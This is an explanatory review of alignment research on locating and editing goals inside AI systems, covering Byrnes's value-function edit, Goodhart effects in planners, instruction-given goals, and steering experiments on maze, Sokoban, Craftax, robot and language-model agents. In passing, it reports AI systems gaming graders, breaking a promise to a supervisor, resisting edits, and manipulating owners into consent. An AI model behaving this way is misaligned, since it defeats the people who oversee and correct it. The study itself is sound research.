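Here, a is how strongly the thought activates a concept, and v is the value of that concept. In this invented example, engineers set the value of human flourishing to 10 and the value of every other concept to 0, and the AI compares two plans. One is to build a clinic, which would help people. The other is to produce videos in which people say the words "human flourishing". The right-hand columns show what happens if the engineers picked activations that respond mostly to the words.

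| Plan | Activation, right concept | Score | Activation, wrong concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a clinic | 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Make videos of people saying the words | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 |

With the wrong concept, the AI makes videos. Raising the value from 10 to 100 doesn't help, because videos still score higher than the clinic, 80 to 60. The wrong concept also responds quite strongly to the clinic, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether it responds to real improvements. Byrnes accepts that this could happen, and the plan relies on the third step to catch it. The AI would also have to learn the difference between the real world and videos, which might take some training with a robot body.

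Under the formula, the thought of ending human flourishing should also score well, because it involves human flourishing. Byrnes answers that such a thought has two stages, with flourishing first present and then absent, and that this reverses the sign. We could write the score as the value times the change in activation, so if the value is 10 and the activation falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 10 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −8. Byrnes isn't certain about the details, and the plan could fail terribly if they are wrong.

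Byrnes chose human flourishing partly because it is easy to find. The target has to be a single concept that the AI can recognise in real situations. This excludes proposals such as "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer", since nobody can tell what that would look like. The target "I am being helpful" runs into what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. To find the right activations, engineers have to observe the AI while it is sincerely being helpful, but they can't tell when it is sincere from its actions, because an AI that is only pretending would act the same way.

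### Objections to the edit

If all other values are zero, the AI might become useless, because even recharging its battery would score 0. Byrnes replies that a perfect planner would still recharge, because the thought "recharge, and so be able to help people later" also involves human flourishing. If that thought activates the concept at 0.3, it scores 3. But real planners can't trace every chore to its final purpose, so they need some value attached directly to useful steps. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade while the AI's normal learning gives new value to whatever helps people flourish.

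The AI would then value a charged battery for its own sake. Its program makes no basic distinction between means and ends, so when it reflects on what it cares about, it might choose the means. Byrnes hopes that it won't, because a useful step normally gets less value than the goal it serves, so flourishing should keep the highest value. This is less reassuring if values add up. Suppose flourishing is worth 10 and three useful habits are worth 4 each. A plan that fully serves the three habits and does nothing for people scores 12, while one that fully serves people and none of the habits scores 10.

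The timing is also difficult, because engineers have to make the edit after the AI understands human flourishing but before it is willing and able to stop them. Byrnes hopes there is a gap between these two points, though nobody knows how wide it would be. He suggests keeping the AI isolated or training it at first only to predict recorded data, so that it learns concepts without learning to act.

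Byrnes thinks the AI is unlikely to deceive itself into believing that people are flourishing when they aren't, because it would judge a plan to do so by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to be tricked into thinking that a paper disc on the ceiling is the moon. A commenter replied that people often accept such substitutes, for instance when they value harmony in a group and end up just avoiding conflict.

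Later learning could also overwrite the value that people put in, because the AI continues to update its value function from its rewards. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests the fifth step above as protection. This step might make the AI somewhat less capable, since useful habits also depend on these updates, but Byrnes thinks engineers could allow new desires as long as they stay weak. A bigger problem is that the step protects only the value, while the world model continues to learn. After an ontology shift, the protected value could be attached to a concept whose meaning has changed.

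### Goodhart's law in a planner

Even a concept that never changes is only approximately right. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The same thing can happen inside a planner that uses an approximate concept as its goal. We can write the score of a plan as

score = true worth + error.

The errors may be small on ordinary plans, so the concept passes every check. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the error is large.

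The harm this does depends on the errors. Suppose a plan's score is its worth plus an error, and the two are independent, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning score is then error. The best of 10 plans scores about 2.2, of which 1.1 is real worth, and the best of a million scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is real worth. Searching more plans makes the planner overrate its choice by more, but it also leads to better plans.

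Rare, large errors are much worse. Suppose the concept scores nearly all plans correctly, from 0 to 10, but one plan in 100,000 is worthless and scores 20. A planner that compares ten plans has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these. A planner that compares a million plans will find about ten on average, and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding none. So the better planner nearly always chooses a worthless plan.

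Learned concepts can have errors of this kind, as when an image classifier labels an apple a toaster after a tiny change to the image. Byrnes expects similar problems with concepts like helpfulness, which are bundles of associations that usually go together. In unusual cases, only some of those associations apply. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some of our ideas of helping and conflicts with others. A planner that can invent new technologies will find many more such cases.

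Engineers could limit the planner to plans similar to those they have checked the concept on. That would suit a delivery robot, which doesn't need original ideas. Byrnes rejects this approach for AGI because a well-behaved AGI may need unusual strategies to compete with dangerous AGIs or stop them.

### How Byrnes's view changed

Byrnes never called the plan better than mediocre, and has become more pessimistic about it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* presents a dilemma. If the value function keeps learning from the reward, it matches the reward more and more closely, including its flaws. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, the AI may learn to kidnap people's families to get their approval. If engineers restrict that learning to protect a goal they wrote in, the AI has to extend the goal to new situations by itself. Byrnes places both the plan and Wentworth's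 proposal in the second case, and thinks the failures there would probably be blatant too, but calls this a "vibe" without a crisp argument behind it.

The post also explains why people may be too optimistic. When we ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, we imagine it and notice whether it seems good to us. The concept seems to work in any situation only because we consult our own moral reactions each time. An AI with the same concept but without those reactions can only judge how well a new situation matches what it has learned.

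A commenter objected that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unusual cases, using moral intuitions they got from somewhere, and that much of human morality comes from culture and argument rather than instinct. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, although people saw the suffering every day. Byrnes had partly anticipated this objection in a footnote: the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may not be new to a language model. This is a fair point about any particular test, but it also means that a model trained on human writing starts with far more guidance than the AI in Byrnes's story.

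By December 2025, Byrnes saw "severe issues" with both the edit and the main alternative, which is to design a reward based on human social instincts. *My AGI safety research* lists the concerns about the edit: it clashes with continuous learning, it depends on how concepts extend to new cases, and it creates a kind of motivation that no human or animal has ever had.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes favours the alternative and is "much more pessimistic" about the edit. He now doubts that anyone can give this kind of AI a complicated goal described in words. The goals that seem possible are concrete, close to a single concept, easy to check immediately, or related to people's feelings. An AI that ruthlessly pursued any of these would be dangerous or not much use against other dangerous AIs. Byrnes therefore wants to add something like human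 pride in being honest and helpful, which would come from a reward for the approval of others.

Neither method is clearly better. Byrnes's favourite version is an AGI that wants to find out the truth about AI risk and discuss it with people. Byrnes expects even this version to fail, though the others seem worse. The objections to the edit are strongest for an AI that learns for years and transforms the world, and much weaker for a robot that stops learning before it leaves the factory and only drives around one town.

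### Choosing a goal by instruction

In 2024, Seth Herd grouped Byrnes's plan and Wentworth's proposal under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". In both, a system first learns about the world by any method that works, and people then choose its goals from the concepts it has formed. Herd added a third method, in which people use ordinary language to tell an agent built on a language model what to do.

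Herd compares the options to ways of explaining kindness to an alien. Training with rewards is like showing the alien many kind acts and hoping it draws the right conclusion, though it might decide they are all about charity. If people could read the alien's mind, they could wait until it thought of kindness and tell it "that". If it knew some of their language, they could use the word "kindness".

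An agent of this kind consists of a language model and a program around it. The program gives the model the goal and the current state of the task, the model writes the next step, and the program carries it out and prompts the model again. The owner of the delivery robot could write "avoid the flower beds unless that would add more than four minutes" and change the sentence the next day without editing any weights or activations. Herd points out that coding agents already keep lists of plans and subgoals and give the model its current goals again at intervals.

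Herd claims that the whole category has several advantages over training with rewards, including better concepts for the system to choose from. A robot that gets one reward per trip has a single number to learn from, while a robot that learns to predict its camera images can check thousands of numbers in every frame against its predictions. The CoinRun results support this claim, since those agents learned from reward alone and did not learn that the coin was the goal.

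But this is an advantage only over learning everything from rewards, and developers now usually apply rewards to models that have already learned a great deal from text. As a commenter told Herd, reward training may then also work by selecting from what the model knows. That would explain why a little training on ethical advice was enough to change how Claude acted under pressure. Training can make the same kind of selection as an edit or an instruction, though less directly.

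Herd also repeats Wentworth's claim that the inner alignment problem disappears. This is not true of instructions in general, because an instruction is only an input, and how the model responds to it depends on weights that training has already set. For example, the late version of o3 usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task. Herd accepts that adding reinforcement learning to an instructed agent brings back the risk of wrong goals, and regards instructions as only one part of keeping such a system safe.

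The best argument for instructions is that people can read and correct them. An owner can see at once that a sentence about flower beds leaves out the vegetable patch, but nobody can spot that omission in a list of activations. Herd doubts that anyone will fully understand a network's concepts, and therefore favours goals like "do what I mean, and check with me", which let people put off choosing a perfect goal and fix mistakes as they appear.

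This works best when the person has a settled view to check. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that human goals are vague and easy to influence, and that it is very hard to distinguish in principle between advising someone and manipulating them. A robot that has to ask before it crosses a garden could learn which way of asking most often gets permission. It might then get its owner's consent to drive through the flowers by persuading them that the flowers were nearly finished anyway.

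## Have goals been found and changed inside trained agents?

Wentworth and Byrnes described edits to systems that didn't exist yet. Other researchers have tried similar edits on small agents that play games, move simulated robot arms or find their way across a grid. It's easy to see where these agents are heading, so researchers can tell that many of the edits changed an agent's course, but it's harder to tell whether they changed its goal.

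### Do agents represent what people want?

Nobody can direct an agent toward a human preference that it doesn't represent. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) argues that agents will learn people's preferences by themselves, because annoyed people get in their way. In the paper's test world, an agent earns reward by collecting apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The agent can switch on an electric fence, which scares the human off but reduces the agent's reward. It does best if it switches the fence on just before the human gets angry.

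Wichers then trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict from the agent's activations whether the human was content. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that saw only the picture of the world scored 0.80, and the best single activation scored 0.88. In a control world where the human's raids did not reduce the agent's reward, the activation classifier scored 0.79, about the same as the one that saw only the picture, so the agent seems to have tracked the human's mood only when the mood affected its reward.

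This is a representation of someone else's preference, which the agent used to time an electric fence. Wichers proposed training the agent further on a new reward made from the classifier, but left that for future work.

A follow-up experiment in *Extraction of human preferences* (Wichers, Volpato and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the shooting game Doom in which a simulated human, drawn as a monster, attacked either the agent or an infected marine. The classifiers had to predict the human's "preference", meaning which of the two it was attacking. With 50 training examples, classifiers that used the agent's network did no better than one trained on the screen, and the team abandoned the idea. A commenter suggested that such experiments need a preference that is hard to read from the screen but easy enough for the agent to have learned. Mislav Jurić, one of the team, agreed and said that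 they had chosen their environments mostly by intuition. The negative result may therefore reflect the choice of Doom more than a general fact about agents.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, went further and edited an agent's target. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, a 3.5-million-weight model that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

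Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for path length, so nearby cheese attracted the agent even when walls made the path to it long. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

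About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations each, or 32,768 activations. The researchers looked through the channels by eye and found 11 whose activations were high wherever the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the move would never have changed in the second case, so they must carry something else as well.

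Next they set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5 at a place they chose. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

To see which squares they could send it to, they looked at the direct path from the start to each square. If the agent takes the right step with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the score for that square is

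(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are per step, so the chance of following a whole path is much lower. An agent that takes each right step with probability 0.647 has only a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. The edits worked worst for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

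Mini and colleagues also made steering vectors. For the "cheese vector", they subtracted the activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely. A direction that sets how much the agent wants cheese should have an effect whether it is added or subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which may explain why adding it did nothing, since the cheese was already in view.

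The edited agent in this experiment acts as if the cheese were somewhere else, but it still goes for cheese when cheese seems near, and the corner still attracts it. The edit is like changing the target coordinates in an A* search. That may be enough for sending an agent to a particular place, but it provides no way to make the agent pursue something other than cheese.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

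Sokoban is a harder test because the game requires planning many moves ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design as the one with path channels. They guessed what a plan must contain and trained probes to detect it. For every square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto that square again and from which side, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe read just 32 activations per square and had 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. Both predicted far better than probes that read the board directly.

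When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, as expected if it used the extra time to plan.

Then they tried to change the plans. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push the last box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each kind. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction such as "down" where the long route begins. They counted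 a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random probes scaled to the same size.

| Layer edited | Agent goes the long way | Same, random probes | Box goes the long way | Same, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied greatly between random probes, so their averages are rough. The trained probes still did much better at every layer.

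These levels were simple and purpose-built. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits in ordinary difficult levels. Editing the planned direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time. The agent often didn't follow an edit that would have got a box stuck against a wall. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. When they stopped editing, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it. They had changed only the square where the box was, so the rest of the old plan was still in the network.

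That recovery is good evidence that the agent kept its goal of getting the boxes onto the targets while replacing a bad plan for doing so. Bush and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent solves the level, so their measure requires the goal to survive. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to editing a goal when they tried to change which target the agent would fill next. That edit worked only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% if any alternative counted.

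Their later study got more control by editing path channels directly. For the agent's own movements, these edits worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The most successful edit, at 99.7%, was to the channels that pass the next move to the output, but it tells us the least about the agent's goal because those channels don't represent where the agent is going.

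Taufeeque and colleagues consider this network the first real example of a mesa-optimizer, because it plans and has a learned value function that differs from its training reward. In their 2024 study, they were more doubtful that the network searches at all, because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan or a step that compares whole plans. Either way, the path channels score moves on one particular board. Nobody has found a part of the network that represents the goal "boxes on targets" and could be edited to represent a different one.

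### Grafting new habits in Craftax

Sokoban has only one goal, so there is little else for a Sokoban agent to be redirected toward. Thomas Bush, the first author of the Sokoban study, therefore used a more open-ended game, Craftax, in *Searching for Goals*. Craftax is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps and then tried to retarget it in two ways.

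In the first attempt to find the agent's current goal, Bush trained probes on its activations to predict what it was about to pursue. They were very accurate, but so were probes trained only on the raw observation, because what's in view and in the inventory usually makes the next sensible task obvious. The accuracy was therefore not good evidence that the probes had found a goal inside the agent. Using their directions as steering vectors also didn't change what the agent pursued.

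The second way was to change weights:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, with a strong penalty on changing the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed ones into the original agent.

Grafting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) made the original agent do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. Agents with grafted weights hunted cows, made torches or built bridges over water.

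Bush suspects that the grafts strengthened habits rather than redirecting any planning. A planner with a goal slot would have one set of weights where someone could write "cow", "torch" or any other goal. The Craftax agent seems to have separate sets of weights for separate tasks, each linking a situation directly to a response, such as seeing coal and digging it up. If so, training with a reward for coal only strengthens the habits that lead to coal, and grafting can only bring out tasks the agent already knows. Bush calls the evidence inconclusive, since some of these weights might evaluate actions against a goal, but thinks habits are more likely. A language model may have learned so many goals from text that this limit would hardly matter.

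The penalty in the first step pushed training to make small changes, so the result shows that a small change is enough but doesn't show that the goal was stored in those 500 weights. Making the graft also requires first training the new behaviour with a reward, which brings back the risk of goal misgeneralisation.

### Why a steering vector can miss the choice

Steering may have failed in Craftax partly because of the vectors used. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) tested several steering methods on a network that had learned to cross a small grid by either of two routes. The aim was to make it favor the upper route, which it took with probability 0.43 without steering. Adding the difference between the mean activations on upper-route and lower-route trips changed the probability to 0.41, and COAST, the method designed for robots, raised it to 0.49.

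The delivery robot shows the problem. Suppose it stands at a gate where it can take the road or the garden. The camera image at the gate is the same on both kinds of trip, so the activations h are the same too, and the difference between them is

h − h = 0.

The activations differ only after the robot has turned. A vector computed from whole trips therefore represents being on the road or in the garden, and adding it at the gate may not affect which way the robot turns.

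Poupart and colleagues used the actions instead. Their vector is the average over recorded steps of

(G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o),

where G is the reward that followed, b is a typical reward, and π(a | o) is the probability of the action a given the observation o. The last factor is the change in activations that would most increase the probability of the action the agent took. Suppose the robot takes the road with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−u·h)), so moving the activations along u makes the road likelier. For a trip by road, the last factor is (1 − p)u, and for a trip through the garden it is −pu. If the road earns +1, the garden earns −1 and b is 0, the average of the two trips is

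½[(1 − p)u + pu] = ½u.

The method finds exactly the direction that controls the choice, although the activations at the gate were identical.

In the experiment, this raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, nearly as much as retraining the weights did (0.86). A vector for the lower route raised its probability from 0.57 to 0.83. The agent still reached its destination, in 4.54 steps on average instead of 4.36. The comparison with the older methods isn't quite even, because the new vector acted on two layers and they acted on one. The argument about the gate doesn't depend on that comparison.

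This experiment comes closest of all these to adding a preference to an agent, because the agent keeps its destination and skill and only favours a different route. But on this grid, a vector that encoded "go up" would work as well as one that encoded "prefer this route". Testing the vector on a mirrored map would show which of the two it encodes.

### Swapping one word inside a robot

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) describes edits to one such model, π0.5, in a simulator. In one scene, one black bowl is on a stove and another is on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction says which to put on a plate. The researchers changed how the model represented a single word in the instruction, without changing the text.

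Researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a robot control model's activations at the word "stove" in its instruction into features. They set the 16 features most specific to "stove" to zero, raised the 16 most specific to "wooden cabinet" to their usual values for that phrase, and put the edited activations back into the model. They repeated this every time the model chose its next movements. When they made the edit in the first layer, the robot picked up the bowl on the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs, even though the instruction still contained the word "stove". Swapping in random features did not redirect the robot in any run.

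Other scenes gave mixed results. The table shows how many of 20 runs completed the other task after an edit in the first layer, using the better of two kinds of autoencoder. Each range covers three random choices of features.

| Change of goal | 16 features per word | Up to 64 features per word | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove → cabinet | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Cabinet → stove | 8 | 20 | 0 |
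| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 0 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 10 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 19 | 3–4 |

Using more features sometimes helped and sometimes ruined the edit, and an engineer couldn't predict which from the table. For cream cheese, random features redirected up to 14 of 20 runs, so the 19 successes there are much weaker evidence than the 20 for the stove. With the other kind of autoencoder, random edits succeeded in up to 17 runs, mostly because they were many times larger than the real difference between the words.

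The scenes were also favourable, because Perales Valdes and Garg kept only those where the instruction clearly mattered. They did this because robots of this kind often ignore their instructions. Even with no instruction, π0.5 completed 61 of 100 runs in the bowl tasks.

In the five scenes where the 16-feature swap worked well, removing the old word's features without adding the new word's redirected at most 1 run in 20. Removing single features had even less effect, and in 39 of 40 tests the robot kept doing its original task at least 80% of the time. The autoencoders weren't essential, because adding a fixed vector, the average difference between the two words' activations, redirected 8 to 10 of 10 runs at double strength. Random vectors of the same size redirected none.

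The part of the model that reads images and text has 18 layers, numbered from 0. Replacing the goal word's activations changed the task only in the early layers, up to layer 6 when the word gave an object's location and up to layer 2 when it named the object. Also replacing the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images changed the task up to layer 13. Presumably, the early layers copy the relevant information from the goal word to other places.

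Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, found a similar cut-off in an older model, OpenVLA. Applying a fixed vector to the instruction at layer 8 redirected 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, fixed vectors and one-off replacements redirected none of 158 runs. At layer 24, Srivastava and Aqlan could still redirect 15 of 18 runs, but only by overwriting the activations for every piece of every movement with values from a run that had the other instruction.

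All of these edits change how the robot reads an order. It competently does the wrong errand, as it would if someone had typed a different word. A standing value would have to hold for every errand, and it would often forbid something, as the owner's preference about flower beds does. Srivastava and Aqlan tested OpenVLA on prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It did the forbidden task in 79% of 120 runs, about as often as it completed a plain instruction (78%), and in the rest it completed no task. A simple detector could read the word "not" perfectly from layer 4, so the model did register it, but it still represented the forbidden task as its goal. None of the ten instructions in the model's last round of training contained a negation, which probably explains much of this. If an owner told such a robot not to drive over the flower bed, it would mostly treat this as an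 instruction to drive over it. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

They also tried using the internal goal representation to detect when a robot continues an old task after its instruction changes. This worked fairly well, but a detector using only the camera image and the instruction text worked about as well.

### Language model agents on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both the behaviour and the internal representations of an agent run by the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent saw a whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

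Rotating the maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit like going right. It also fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text that keys mean progress in games, and that the stated goal didn't fully suppress this. If so, an engineer who found and replaced the stated goal would not remove the agent's tendency to go for keys.

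Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the maze from inside the model. A small non-linear probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy, while a linear probe reached only 39.1% on mazes of the size where the non-linear one did best. They then used the decoded map to check whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its apparent beliefs about the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Some of this agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open maze. The figure was indeed highest in fairly open mazes, at 88.4%, and fell to 37.4% in the most closed ones. Still, the comparison is a useful way to distinguish mistakes caused by an inaccurate map from those caused by a wrong goal.

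Changing the map was much harder than reading it. Replacing activations affected the agent's moves only when the researchers did it in all layers at once, and only at the maze text or just before the answer.

A follow-up with the same model, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared edits to activations with edits to the model's written reasoning. The researchers edited the activations of up to 12 tokens just before the model had to answer. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with ones from another decision worked 20.8% of the time at the best layer. Edits elsewhere might work better, because the researchers chose this location after finding that a probe there could measure how decided the model was,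 rather than what it had decided.

Editing the model's written reasoning worked far better. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. When the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. This favours Herd's view that people should give such agents their goals in words, but it also means that anyone who can add a sentence to the reasoning can change what the agent does.

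### The rate of exchange

For the delivery robot, the maze edit would be like giving it a false address. The Sokoban edits would change its route to the correct address, the Craftax grafts would make it favor one kind of errand more, and the word swaps would make it misread its orders. None of these edits sets a number like w, the rate at which the robot trades minutes against damage.

Poupart and colleagues changed which of two routes an agent favours, which could be a step towards setting how long a detour it will accept to avoid a given amount of damage. Testing this would require varying the length of the detour. With w = 4, the robot should accept a three-minute detour to avoid one unit of damage and refuse a five-minute one. If an edit makes it avoid the garden however long the detour, the engineers have imposed a ban instead of a trade-off, and if it turns left at every gate, they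 have only given it a habit of turning left.

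## How well do internal edits carry human preferences in language models?

The researchers who moved a maze agent's cheese or swapped "stove" for "cabinet" picked each new goal by hand. Developers of language models already have large collections of people's preferences, which they normally use for training. Most are comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

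The same pairs can also guide an internal edit that pushes the model's activations towards the preferred side.

### From pairs of answers to a direction

The simplest method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). For each of N questions, researchers pair an answer that shows some behaviour with one that shows the opposite. They then average the differences in activations at one layer, which Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes as

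v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Researchers add αv to the model's activations while it writes. A negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Common targets are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination (making things up).

CAA relies on someone deciding in advance that sycophancy is bad and which answers count as sycophantic, rather than learning what people like from ordinary comparisons. A language model often writes the examples. The vector v also picks up any other consistent difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. If the sycophantic answers are usually longer, v will also make answers longer, but length cancels out if they are longer in half of the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half.

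An early attempt to capture preferences in general, instead of one named behaviour, was RAHF, short for representation alignment from human feedback. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, describe a version with three steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on the preferred answers and another copy on the rejected ones.
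2. Give both copies the same question and answer, and subtract the second copy's activations from the first's. The result is v.
3. Train a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA, so that the original model's activations move by αv.

The loss in the third step is the distance between the activations the model now has and the ones it should have:

loss = ‖h_new − (h_old + αv)‖

In another version, which did slightly better, a single model learned both roles and switched between them depending on its instructions. The base was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and the pairs came from the UltraFeedback dataset. Liu and colleagues describe these pairs as human preferences, although GPT-4 supplied the ratings. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for DPO. Human evaluators preferred the model's answers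 to DPO's in 41% of cases and preferred DPO's in 21%.

They also preferred RAHF to RLHF by 88% to 1%, but that comparison means little because the RLHF training had probably gone wrong. The RLHF model won only 44.7% of its contests with the older OpenAI model, while a model simply trained on the preferred answers won 73.5%.

RAHF's first step is ordinary training on preference data, and the method did worse without that step. So training taught the copies what people prefer, and the internal edit transferred the difference between the copies to the original model. The result is again a change to the weights, and Liu and colleagues chose the strength of that change before training the weights.

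### Following a value function

RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the language model's weights alone and trains a second, much smaller network to score its internal states. This value function V predicts the reward that a finished answer will get from a reward model. At the last token of an answer, V should equal that reward, and at every earlier token it should equal V one token later. In use, an algorithm looks for the change to the model's state that would raise V fastest, and makes a small change in that direction:

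u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

Here s is the model's state before the edit, u is the edit so far, and α is the size of each step. The algorithm repeats this step many times per token.

This edit depends on the current activations, unlike a fixed steering vector. Suppose the state is a single number x and V(x) = −(x − 2)², which is highest at x = 2. At x = 0, the slope is 4, so a step with α = 0.1 moves x to 0.4. The slope there is 3.2, so the next step moves x to 0.72. If x is already 2, the slope is 0 and the algorithm doesn't change x.

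In RE-Control, as in Byrnes's plan, a learned value function scores the language model's internal states. But in RE-Control an outside procedure uses that function to change the model's activations, and the model itself doesn't use it to choose anything.

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, point out that RE-Control learns only from the scores of single answers, although the data consist of comparisons. Their version adds two terms to the loss:

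margin = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

regulariser = (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The margin term is 0.31 if V scores the preferred answer 1 and the rejected one 0, and 1.31 if those scores are swapped. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the margin term, so V learns from comparisons only which answer is better and by how much. The general level of the scores has to come from the reward model. The regulariser keeps the scores of the model's own answers close to those of answers that people preferred.

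Pref-CTRL's gains over RE-Control depended on the judge. On questions from Reddit answered by Vicuna-7B, a Llama judge preferred Pref-CTRL's answers to the human-preferred ones 73.5% of the time, and RE-Control's 66.8% of the time. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the figures were 53.7% and 53.5%. DPO, which changes the weights, scored 71.8% with the Llama judge and 56.3% with GPT-5.1. On two datasets that V had not trained on, Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control by about 2 points.

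Optimising too hard against V made the answers worse. The average reward was highest with 100 steps of size 0.5, and fell when Ashrafi and colleagues used more or larger steps. V was meant to predict that reward, so the search had begun to exploit V's errors, as a planner does when its concept of the goal is slightly wrong. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, using the margin term alone lowered one win rate from 85.4% to 82.5%. The researchers attribute this drop to over-optimisation, and adding the regulariser brought the rate back to 85.6%.

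### Training a vector to prefer one answer

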